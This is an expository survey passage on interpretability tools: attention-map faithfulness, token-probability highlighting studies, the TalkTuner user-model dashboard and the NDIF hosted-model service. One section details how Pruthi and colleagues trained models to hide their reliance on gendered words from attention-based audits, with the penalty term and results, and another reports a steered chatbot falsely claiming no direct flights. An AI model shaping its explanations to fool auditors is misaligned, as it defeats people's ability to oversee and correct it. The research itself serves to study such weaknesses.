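Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two often conflated qualities of an explanation: faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model arrived at its output, and plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. A display can have either quality without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful one possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation describes the model's reasoning.

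They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A display that helps users perform better isn't necessarily faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the answer. Even a controlled trial of the interfaces in the previous section would therefore measure usefulness, not faithfulness.

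Jacovi and Goldberg expect researchers to find counterexamples to every explanation, since all explanations simplify. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. That approach fits the 2019 evidence better than either paper's title does, because attention matched the other measures fairly well in the simple network but poorly in the recurrent one, and it behaved differently for patients with and without diabetes.

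### A model trained to hide what it uses

So far, nobody in the dispute had assumed a dishonest developer. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how little effort deception takes. The developer lists the words that should not appear in the attention map, such as "she" or "Mr", and adds a penalty to the training objective:

R = −λ log(1 − Σₜ aₜmₜ)

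Here mₜ is 1 for a listed word and 0 for any other, so the sum is the total attention on listed words. The penalty is 0.69λ if they receive half of the attention and about 0.01λ if they receive 1%.

One of the group's recurrent models predicted from a short biography whether a physician was a surgeon. The researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data, which encouraged the model to rely on gender. Gendered words received 50.3% of the attention before the researchers manipulated it and 0.08% afterwards, when accuracy was still 96.4%. A model given no gendered words reached 93.3%.

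The gap was wider in a test where the model had to identify a person's gender and only the pronouns showed the answer with certainty. Accuracy was 63.3% without pronouns and 100% with them, and it stayed at 100% after training reduced the attention on pronouns to below a millionth of one per cent. When the researchers then set that attention to zero, accuracy was still above 99%, because the model's recurrent network had already passed the information to neighbouring words. A simpler model that couldn't do this lengthened the pronouns' vectors instead, so small weights could still have a large effect. A weight of 0.01 on a vector a hundred times longer contributes as much as a weight of 1 on the original.

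The method also worked on BERT, a transformer with many attention heads, even when the penalty applied to whichever head attended most to the listed words. An auditor who inspected the heads one at a time would have found none that attended much to those words. In a sentiment task, however, the two smaller kinds of model lost much of their accuracy when the method moved their attention away from the listed words.

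The group showed three graduate students the surgeon–physician predictions, with words highlighted by attention, using 50 examples for each version of the model. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the original model's predictions and 0% of the manipulated model's, though the manipulated model also relied on gender. They rated how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, giving the original model 3.00 out of 4 and the manipulated one 2.67. A model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method scored only 1.00, because it often put all its attention on one uninformative word.

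Answers from three students can't show how often professional auditors would be fooled. But the students agreed almost perfectly, and they answered as one would expect of people who could judge only from the highlights. Replacing "Ms" with "Mr" to see whether the prediction changes would have been simpler and would have served them better. This check needs only black-box access, but the auditor must already suspect that gender affects the prediction.

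### Attention in large language models

Raw attention maps are harder to read in large language models. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) gives the example of a model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer, which produces 1,152 maps for one text. Many heads also attend mostly to the first token, even when it is only a meaningless start marker. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this "attention sink" sometimes receives 20–50% of all attention. A head's weights must sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that the sink is useful because it keeps the model from mixing information between tokens too much.

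If a designer hides the first token and rescales the other weights, an idle head can look active. For example, if the first token has a weight of 0.96 and "waste" has 0.03, rescaling raises "waste" to 0.75. The first token may also play a role in the prediction. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that it carries information about the whole input and affects the output.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, revisited the 2019 question with small open language models. They raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which increased the attention on these tokens by 16–24%. Predictions didn't improve in two models and seemed to get worse in a third, while the effects in a fourth were mixed. They conclude that average attention describes a model's behaviour more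 than it controls it. The experiment gives only limited support for this conclusion, because the increase was from about 1.1% to at most 1.4% of a position's attention, they checked it only over short distances, and they ran two of the models with just two random seeds.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to altered attention weights also applies here, since nobody trained these models to work with altered weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar concern by requiring that tests of faithfulness use only changes that the model's training prepared it for.

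Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use attention to predict something they can check, namely how much less likely an answer becomes when part of the input is missing. Averaging the weights over all heads predicts this well for some models and badly for others. Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient:

influence of a passage = Σ over heads of (coefficient of the head × its attention to the passage)

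The coefficients were learned by blocking random parts of 2,000 texts, 32 times each, and recording how the probability of the answer changed. In one example, a model outputs 21 yards as the length of a football player's shortest field goal. One attention head attends to the distances 27, 21 and 25 in the source text, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated words.

After this training, AT2 needs no further deletions. It did about as well as methods that run the model at least 32 more times for every answer. It took less than half the time of a single run, even with attention software that doesn't store the weights. It also traced a reasoning model's answer back to its reasoning trace. The tests used ordinary models, not ones trained to deceive. Manipulated attention would probably spoil the predictions, and someone who can still delete passages would notice by doing so.

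AT2 estimates which passages mattered but not why a head attended to them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) addresses that question. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The model attends to the earlier "Sally", but the researchers remark that this is not a useful explanation. An attention score is a product of two hidden states, so they split each state into features, which are directions that a separately trained network has linked to recognisable concepts, and calculated how much each pair of features adds to the score. They found that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally" for these heads, the model predicted generic aunt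 names instead.

They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, later heads make up for it. If so, a head may matter even when altering it alone leaves the output unchanged. The method also explains individual scores better than final weights, because softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at all positions. Researchers still have to work out by hand why a head ignored the other words. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, presented at ICML 2026, still describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

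## Showing word probabilities to readers and programmers

The decoder uses word probabilities directly to choose each token, so their role in producing the output isn't in doubt, whereas researchers have disagreed about the role of attention. It is less clear what people can do with these probabilities. Researchers have tested whether students, programmers, translators and people with medical questions do better when they can see them.

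### Recognising machine-written text

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) is the clearest success. It colours each word of a text by how highly a language model ranks it as a continuation of the words before it. Words in the top 10 are green, those in the top 100 yellow, those in the top 1,000 red, and the rest purple. The tool doesn't need access to the model that generated the text, because it runs its own small public model, such as the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

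The colours made GPT-2 text recognisable because the decoder favoured likely words. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 before rescaling. If the most likely word has a probability of 0.5 and a rare one 0.001, the ratio between them grows from 500 to about 7,200. Some of the GPT-2 samples came from a stricter method that allows only the top 40 candidates at each step. Words outside GPT-2's top 100 appeared 2.41 times as often in human texts as in generated ones. A page of GPT-2 output is therefore almost entirely green and yellow, while a newspaper article has red and purple scattered through it.

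In the experiment, 35 students from a university class on language processing judged five texts without colours and then, after a short tutorial, five with colours. Each set contained two paragraphs from the *New York Times*, two texts by GPT-2 and one by Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s system for automatic reports on local sports and elections. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%. The first figure is low, since three of every five texts were generated and a student who called everything fake would have scored 60%. The coloured round always came second, so practice and the tutorial may account for some of the gain, and the paper's claim that people improved "without any prior training" seems somewhat overstated.

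The 72% figure doesn't show how well people would recognise text from current chatbots, because the method works only if the writing program favours words that the detecting model also ranks highly. *DeepTrust* (2022), a framework for retrieving financial information, already describes GLTR as less effective on text from models other than BERT and GPT-2. Gehrmann and colleagues also expected hidden prompts to cause problems, and chatbots nearly always respond to instructions that the reader hasn't seen. If someone asks for an essay that mentions axolotls, "axolotl" is a likely word for the chatbot but an unlikely one for a detector that has only the essay.

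### Improbable code and wrong code

GLTR's users want to know who wrote a text, and word probabilities are direct evidence about that. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether probabilities also help programmers judge whether code from a model works.

Researchers recruited 30 employees of a large technology company and gave each three short programs to correct, with ten minutes for each program. OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, had written the programs, and all contained errors. Each participant saw one program without highlights, one with highlights on tokens that Codex had given a probability below 0.694, and one with highlights on tokens that other programmers tended to change. To find these, the researchers had nine other people correct the code beforehand, six per program, and highlighted whatever at least four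 of the six had edited. The two methods highlighted almost the same amount of text overall.

| Highlights | Average time (minutes) | Unit tests passed | Highlighted tokens left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 38.3% | – |
| Low probability | 9.6 | 30.0% | 73.9% |
| Likely edits | 8.6 | 50.0% | 35.3% |

Highlighting improbable tokens brought no benefit on any measure. Highlighting likely edits made people significantly faster than highlighting improbable tokens, but only marginally faster than no highlights (p = 0.066), and the differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. The time limit makes the comparison harder to interpret, because 70% of participants ran out of time with no highlights or with improbable tokens highlighted, compared with 44% with likely edits highlighted.

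One of the programs converted numbers to base 7 and wrongly added a "0" to every result. The likely-edit method highlighted exactly that "0". The low-probability method highlighted "class", "if", "else" and "return", all of which were correct.

Variable names show why this happens. Suppose a program needs a name for a running sum, and the model gives "total" a probability of 0.35, "count" 0.30, "result" 0.20, "acc" 0.10 and everything else 0.05. Any of the four names would work, so the model had a 95% chance of producing a usable one. It writes "total", and the tool highlights the name because its own probability is only 0.35. If the model then adds the stray "0" with a probability of 0.9, the tool leaves it unmarked. Generation probability measures how often the model would write that exact token at that point, so it falls when several good options split the probability. Adding up the probabilities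 of equivalent names would remove the false alarm but would not expose the "0", because a model can give a high probability to a mistake.

The likely-edit highlights came from people who had corrected the same code, so they were close to an answer key. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a general tool could learn from large logs of programmers' edits, but they didn't build one. Even with this unusually good guidance, participants on average rated the highlights neither useful nor useless. Some complained that a highlight didn't show whether to delete something, add something or rewrite the line.

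### Highlights with alternatives

A coding assistant can address that complaint by showing what else the model might have written. In *HiLDe*, Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) started from the same problem. Raw uncertainty marked harmless names and debug messages but missed popular functions that were wrong for the job. Their assistant takes the most probable alternatives at each step and has the model continue each one to the end of the line. A second language model then judges whether the change would affect how the program behaves, and the assistant highlights only the steps where it would.

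The programmer can open a list of alternatives, read a short explanation of each and pick one, and the model then rewrites the rest. This is the same operation as clicking on "dark" in Seq2Seq-Vis, but the user doesn't need to know what a beam is. The tool's developer still needs the probabilities of the rejected tokens and a way to continue from any of them, so the group ran an open-weight model on its own hardware.

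Eighteen programmers, sixteen of them students, each solved two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant. The ordinary assistant used the same model and offered up to five complete alternative solutions. The researchers chose tasks on which the model was likely to write insecure code. With HiLDe, participants left 31% fewer vulnerabilities in their programs (2.67 on average, compared with 3.89) and took about twice as long to accept a suggestion. Everyone who did the password task with the ordinary assistant submitted code that stored passwords insecurely, because that assistant never offered a better method.

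The experiment tested highlights, alternatives and explanations together, so it doesn't show how much the probabilities contributed. The list of alternatives could also narrow people's attention. In a task about restricting access to files, many HiLDe users chose a safer function from the list, but none added the further check needed to fix the problem completely. The only participant who did so was using the ordinary assistant and had consulted the documentation.

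Highlights alone had some effect on professional translators. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 of them to correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some worked without highlights, while others saw highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty, on a separate model trained to find errors, or on the edits of three other professionals. The researchers measured the translation model's uncertainty by running it ten times with random parts of the network switched off and recording how much each word's log-probability varied.

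None of the highlights made translators systematically faster, and most translators said they were not useful. But translators who had highlights corrected 16–20% more of the serious errors that the researchers had planted by hand, such as reversed negations. Only the highlights based on the model's uncertainty marked all of the planted errors in both languages. This result probably overstates how well the method works, because the model might never have made these errors itself and may well give its own mistakes a higher and steadier probability. The groups were also very small, with three translators per type of highlight in each language.

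### Shading the words of a chatbot's answer

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested word shading on answers to medical questions. Their 192 participants, mostly graduates and none of them in medical jobs, each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with the help of prepared answers from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. Half of those answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw plain answers, and another saw each word on a red background that grew darker as the model's uncertainty rose. For a word of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the researchers calculated

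uncertainty = 1 − exp((log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

This average can hide a doubtful choice of word. Suppose a drug's name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.99 and 0.99. The low first probability reflects uncertainty about which drug to name, while the first token almost determines the other two. The formula gives an uncertainty of 0.42, although the probability of the whole name is only about 0.20.

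Shading raised people's agreement with the chatbot from 67% to 73% of answers, but their accuracy stayed at about 65%. They accepted more of the chatbot's correct answers (89% instead of 83%) and more of its wrong ones (57% instead of 52%). Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display reassured people, which seems plausible because a few dark words make the rest of the answer look checked. Some participants used the shading to decide what to verify, while others called it visual noise.

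Two other groups saw the model's stated confidence, either as one score for the whole answer or as a score for each step of its argument. Neither display improved accuracy, and people who saw a score for each step searched the web less and followed fewer links. The study can't isolate the effect of finer detail, because these scores came from asking the model for a number, while the shading came from token probabilities. The researchers also did not correct any of the scores for overconfidence, showing them as a current chatbot might. Better-calibrated scores, or questions closer to what people already know, could give different results.

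A well-placed warning helps only if the person can judge the text it marks. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 Python programmers machine-written assertions, which are statements of what a piece of code should do. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident both times. The experiment didn't involve probabilities, but it suggests that many programmers would approve an error even when it was correctly highlighted.

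### A fully visible model and its mistakes

All these displays show a small part of a calculation that nobody could follow in full. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used models simple enough to show completely. In four experiments with about 3,800 people recruited online, participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. The simpler of two versions was

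price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

Some participants saw the formula with its numbers, and others saw only the price it predicted. One of the formula's two versions used eight features. All participants saw the same apartments, and nearly all the predictions were identical across displays.

People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version. Following the predictions more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. The important test was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, for which the formula adds far too much, $700,000, for the two extra bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's workings corrected this overestimate less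 than people who couldn't. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups' corrections did not differ significantly.

In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Seeing the formula made no significant difference to this group, but it again made corrections smaller for those who saw no message. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted people from how unusual the apartment was. In the first two experiments, participants also had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own, and those who knew the formula may have stuck to a guess that was too high. This can't be the whole explanation, because the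 effect remained in the fourth experiment, which had no guessing step.

A regression's coefficients fully and faithfully describe how it reaches a price, whereas attention weights and word probabilities don't do this for a language model. So even a perfectly faithful display doesn't guarantee that people will notice errors. The effect may differ in size or direction for language models, because the experiments covered one kind of model, one task and laypeople. The researchers expect that other tasks or expert users could give different results. Reading an answer or repairing a program also differs from adjusting a price.

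The researchers' suggestions for designers are easier to transfer. They suggest asking users for their own judgement first, warning them about unusual cases, and showing the internals only on request. The researchers had themselves benefited from seeing the internals. They knew from the bathroom coefficient where the model would fail, and designed the test apartments accordingly.

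## A dashboard of what a chatbot assumes about its user

Attention weights and word probabilities describe single tokens, which mean little to most chatbot users. *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) proposed showing users what the chatbot has inferred about them. Its example is in Portuguese, where speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they address. ChatGPT used masculine forms with one user, even while advising on clothes for a formal event, and switched to feminine forms when she mentioned a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg guessed that the network represents the user's gender in every language, although it doesn't show in English. They argue that a 53-year-old in London would want to know if she was getting advice meant for a teenager in Cleveland.

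Viégas and Wattenberg called the chatbot's representation of its user the user model. A system model would represent the chatbot's own state, such as whether it is producing fiction or fact. They proposed displaying both on simple gauges next to the conversation. Even unreliable gauges could help. A Tesla's screen sometimes shows nearby cars jumping between lanes, which reminds the driver that the car detects its surroundings imperfectly. The proposal was speculative in 2023, since Viégas and Wattenberg had run no user studies and had no specific evidence of either model in any large system.

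A year later, they and ten others built a prototype called TalkTuner, described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It displays the chatbot's assumptions about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status as bars with percentages, and lets the user change them.

### Reading four attributes

The researchers worked with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot from Meta with 5,120 numbers in each hidden state. They had no real conversations labelled with users' attributes, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat itself to generate 13,900 conversations, and prompted the models to make each one reflect a particular kind of user, such as a male user. The categories were four age groups, two genders, and three levels each of education and socioeconomic status. The researchers dropped a non-binary category because the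 generated data conflated gender identity with sexual orientation.

To read an attribute such as gender, the program adds the start of a reply, "I think the gender of this user is", to the conversation and takes the hidden state at the last token of that text. One probe per category then computes a probability from that state. On conversations not used in training, these reading probes were right 94–98% of the time.

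Asking the chatbot worked much less well. It declined to guess the user's gender in 88% of conversations. In one case, the middle layers favoured the correct gender, but the last two layers overrode it. Forcing the chatbot to begin its answer with a similar half-sentence raised accuracy on gender to 86%.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) concludes that the probes' high accuracy neither establishes nor rules out a user model. Garg trained a classifier on the same conversations that saw only short sequences of words and letters and used no language model. It scored 0.98 for age, 0.92 for gender, 0.97 for education and 0.96 for socioeconomic status, practically the same as the reading probes. The invented users' wording revealed these attributes, as the instructions required. Chen and colleagues had argued that their probes do more than pick up the raw text, since accuracy generally rises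 in deeper layers.

A test on comments by 3,044 Reddit users is more informative because real people wrote them. Without further training, the reading probe for gender reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Attributing this result to the language model would require testing a text-only classifier on the same comments.

### Steering the answers

To change an attribute, TalkTuner uses a second set of probes, called control probes. The researchers trained these on the hidden state at the end of the user's own message, without the added half-sentence. The program takes a direction v from a control probe's weights and replaces the hidden state h with h + 8v in layers 20 to 29, repeating this until the reply is complete.

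Suppose v has length 1. The push then raises the dot product v · h by 8, whatever the message was about. A score of −3, which corresponds to a probability of 5%, becomes 5, or 99%. Since the push always changes the probe's reading, only the chatbot's answers can show whether the direction affects the model's behavior.

For each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions and generated two answers to each, steered in opposite directions, such as towards "female" and "male". GPT-4 then picked the answer that better suited one of the two groups, and the steering counted as successful if that answer had been steered towards that group.

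| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reading probes | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy of control probes | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Steering success with reading probes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Steering success with control probes | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A user in Los Angeles asked for the best way to get to Hawaii. The unaltered chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. With the user's assumed socioeconomic status set to low, it said that no direct flights were available. This was false, whereas recommending the cheaper flight could have been considerate. A user who saw only this answer would have had little reason to doubt it.

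These results show that the directions can change what the chatbot writes, but not that the presumed attribute shaped any particular reply. GPT-4 had to choose one of two answers, so guessing would have scored 0.5. A slight difference in tone also counted as much as a false claim about flights. Pushing with strength 8 in ten layers may change the chatbot's hidden states more than real users do.

The bars and the buttons also rely on different probes. The half-sentence "I think the gender of this user is" may lead the model to infer a gender it would not have inferred when answering a question about flights. The reading probes' directions also steer the answers, though less reliably, so the two sets of probes are probably related. But a user who sees "female: 90%" can't conclude that the presumed gender affected the reply next to it. To find out, researchers could neutralise the presumed gender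 during ordinary conversations and check whether the replies change.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) separates three questions: whether outsiders can read demographic information from a model, whether that information matches how real groups differ, and whether the model uses it. To address the second, the paper compares the positions of 169 groups in a model's internal representations with those groups' answers to Pew opinion surveys. A dashboard could accurately display a model's assumptions about its user even if those assumptions were largely stereotypes.

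### Nineteen people try it

Chen and colleagues recruited 19 people, 16 of them students or researchers. All had college degrees, and nine had doctorates. Each asked for advice on a party outfit, a holiday and an exercise plan, using a plain chatbot for one task, a chatbot with the dashboard for another, and a chatbot with the dashboard and controls for the third.

After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Eight participants were surprised that a user model existed and was so accurate. However, the study participants' demographics were easy to guess. All of them had a college degree, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so labelling everyone "adult, female, college-educated" would have been right at least 82% of the time.

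Accuracy averaged 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women over all turns. When one woman wrote that she didn't own any dresses, the dashboard showed a man with little schooling. It showed the same for another woman who asked for camping ideas. Chen and colleagues caution that the sample is small and the difference may not be statistically significant.

The dashboard is meant to show what the chatbot assumes about the user, but these percentages compare it with the user's actual traits. When one man had not mentioned his gender, the dashboard showed "female" and the chatbot suggested dresses. The dashboard had his gender wrong but apparently matched the chatbot's assumption. The researchers saw this kind of match several times. It is probably the best argument for the display, which gave the man a likely reason for the bad advice and a button to correct it.

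Participants also used the controls to see what other people would be told, and nearly half of them found biased answers. When one participant set his socioeconomic status towards low, the chatbot shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days, a bias the researchers had not expected. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. One woman asked why, when she said she was a girl, the chatbot hadn't recommended hiking.

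Such discoveries are good starting points for an audit, but each is based on only a few replies. A large change to the hidden states could shorten an itinerary for reasons unrelated to social class. Auditors could distinguish a bias from a side effect by repeating the request many times and comparing the results with those from equally large changes in unrelated directions.

### Wanting a dashboard and deciding better with it

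The participants liked TalkTuner. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their desire to see the user model in future at 6.11 on average, and their desire for the control buttons at 6.00. They were also significantly more willing to use the chatbot with the full dashboard than the plain chatbot.

None of this measures whether participants made better decisions. A dream holiday has no correct answer, and the questionnaire didn't test whether people noticed false statements like the one about flights. Chen and colleagues report randomising the order of the tasks but don't mention randomising the order of the interfaces. If everyone started with the plain chatbot and finished with the controls, practice and novelty may explain part of the preference. That order makes sense because people can't forget the dashboard once they have seen it, but testing each interface on a separate group would have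 solved the problem. Participants also filled in no questionnaire after using the dashboard without controls, so we can't tell from the ratings how much they valued seeing the user model and how much they valued changing it.

Five participants preferred the buttons to writing long prompts about themselves. The study did not test simply typing "I'm a man", which requires no access to hidden states. Chen and colleagues argue that chatbots can stop taking such statements into account and that typed details remain in the chat history. Both points are reasonable, but three participants noticed that the user model also kept changing and no longer reflected what they had said at the start.

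Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how well the dashboard described them. The dashboard's accuracy is a poor guide to the chatbot's other answers, because a chatbot can represent someone's age correctly and still be wrong about flights. An accurate dashboard might also make the chatbot's mistakes easier to overlook, much as visible formulas made people estimating apartment prices more likely to miss a model's mistakes.

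*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) compared a circular chart of a chatbot's predicted traits with a plain interface. Online participants wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot, and the chart used the model's hidden states for those instructions to predict traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The chart was meant to warn users, but it increased their trust and didn't change how they revised their instructions. Participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits when measured against the model's activations, which shows that they disagreed with the chart but not whether they or the chart better predicted the chatbot's behaviour.

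*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) comes closer to measuring better judgement. It reports that a display of the system model helped people keep their expectations in line with a chatbot's behaviour as it drifted during a conversation. This does not establish whether a view of the user model has a similar benefit. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, Viégas and Wattenberg want to test how TalkTuner empowers people.

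Similar displays have appeared outside universities. Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *Dashboards for AI*, mention interfaces from the company Goodfire and the non-profit Transluce that show selected features of a chatbot and let users adjust them. These interfaces don't explicitly cover the chatbot's model of its user.

### Discomfort and privacy

Five participants in the TalkTuner study found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred about them. One woman felt "a little offended" at not being understood. A man pointed out that if someone's friends tease him for seeming feminine, the chatbot might also classify him as feminine. Correcting a mistake can be unpleasant too, since a poor user may have to click on "low" for socioeconomic status to get suitable advice.

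Viégas and Wattenberg had expected such reactions. In 2023 they wrote that a coding assistant might accurately estimate a programmer's skill, and that some programmers would feel insulted to see the estimate. They suggested showing only what is true, necessary and kind. But a low estimate of someone's ability may be what makes the answers worse, and hiding it would leave that person with no explanation. The woman who felt offended said she would still rather see the user model and adjust it than have it hidden.

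Seven participants worried about privacy, three of them specifically about targeted advertising. Others appreciated that the dashboard revealed a risk they would otherwise have missed. Both reactions make sense, because a probe turns a hidden state into a statement about someone's age or class that a provider could store. Chen and colleagues consider it an advantage that steering keeps personal details out of the chat history, but this protects users only if the provider doesn't log the dashboard's bars and button settings. Each probe took about three minutes to train on a single graphics processor, so a provider could easily collect this information without showing it to anyone.

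Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge that a malicious user could use the gauges to push a chatbot into harmful behaviour faster. They believe the benefits outweigh this risk, and compare the gauges to a speedometer, which may tempt some drivers to speed but makes driving safer overall. In 2025 they added that steerable dashboards could help protect vulnerable users such as children. Someone other than the child would have to hold the controls, because a child could set the age bar to "adult".

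## Opening the inside of a hosted model

TalkTuner's developers had downloaded the model behind their dashboard and could modify it freely. A commercial provider uses one copy of its model to answer many customers at once. To offer a similar dashboard, or to give researchers the numbers behind it, the provider would have to get hidden states out of its graphics processors (GPUs) without slowing down other customers' replies.

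### How much data a model produces

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8,192 numbers in each hidden state and 64 attention heads per layer. At two bytes per number, the hidden states of one token take up

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 MB

and those of 1,000 tokens 1.3 GB. The text itself, at roughly four characters per token, takes up about 4 KB. Attention maps are larger still, because every head has a weight for each pair of positions. For 1,000 tokens, that makes

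80 × 64 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 10 GB

The mask sets almost half of these weights to zero, and leaving them out saves about 5 GB. A text ten times as long has ten times as many hidden states but a hundred times as many attention weights, which take up about a terabyte if the zeros are included.

If a server running this model generates 2,000 tokens a second across all its customers, its hidden states would come to 2.6 GB a second. This output is twice what a ten-gigabit network connection can carry, and storing the hidden states would take about 226 terabytes a day.

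Few people need all of this data. A TalkTuner probe, for example, reads a single hidden state of about 10 KB, and a provider that ran the probe itself would only have to send the user a percentage. Researchers have built working systems that run the user's analysis where the model runs and return the result, and others that copy the raw values out faster.

### Sending the experiment to the model

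*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming library and a service for experimenting on a model's internals. A researcher writes an experiment with the library, NNsight, and the service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), runs it on a large open-weight model that it has already loaded. The US National Science Foundation supports NDIF. In one example, the user gives Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and sets three numbers in the feed-forward block of layer 16 to 10, and the model gives "lie" as the next word.

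Python normally carries out each line of a program immediately. NNsight instead records the lines of the experiment and turns them into a graph of operations, which it sends to the server. The server then combines this graph with the model's own computation:

1. A "getter" passes a value, such as a hidden state, from the model to the user's operations.
2. The server carries out those operations, for instance adding a steering vector.
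3. A "setter" puts the result back into the model, which continues from there.
4. The server returns only the values the user has marked for saving.

The combined graph must not contain a loop. A user can read layer 10 and use the result to change layer 20, but can't do the reverse in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 10. According to NDIF's documentation, newer versions extract the user's code and run it in a separate thread, and hooks supply the values.

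Many users can share one copy of the model because the server blocks direct access to the weights and accepts only operations on an approved list. A user who wants to know what different weights would do can instead change the values that the existing weights produce, which leaves the model unchanged for everyone else. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon, by contrast, lets researchers run any code, so each needs a separate copy of the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues evaluated their service for speed. A commercial provider would also need to know how well the approved list would hold up against a hostile user.

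The speed tests involved replacing hidden states in models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On a machine reserved for one researcher, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF avoided this wait because its models were already loaded. Sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay. The remote run was faster overall for models with about three billion parameters or more, although a busy service would add waiting time.

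They also compared NDIF with Petals, a system that spreads a model's layers over many people's computers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text generation. NDIF was much faster when the user wanted to change a hidden state, because Petals had to send the state to the user's machine and back. The test connection carried about 60 MB a second, so sending the 1.3 GB in the example above would take about 22 seconds.

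NDIF was running in 2026. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes a service that runs on GPUs at the University of Illinois and is free for educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Anyone can install NNsight on their own hardware. A web application called Workbench lets people run experiments on NDIF's models without programming. NDIF's instructions for new users list several sizes of Llama 3.1 and versions of DeepSeek-R1 among the hosted models. In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also showed OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and an image generator, and stated that NDIF could load other models on request.

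Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, so the service offers large models but not the newest ones. These models are still an improvement on what researchers had been using. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on the internals of models and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%.

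NDIF comes close to the level of access that Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box. Its developers argue in *NDIF resilient ecosystem* that it lets researchers study and modify a hosted model without needing their own copy. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider the design technically feasible for commercial providers and encourage them to adopt it. The software may be feasible, but a company with secret weights must also consider that users might work out some of them from the values the server returns. This doesn't matter for NDIF because its models are public.

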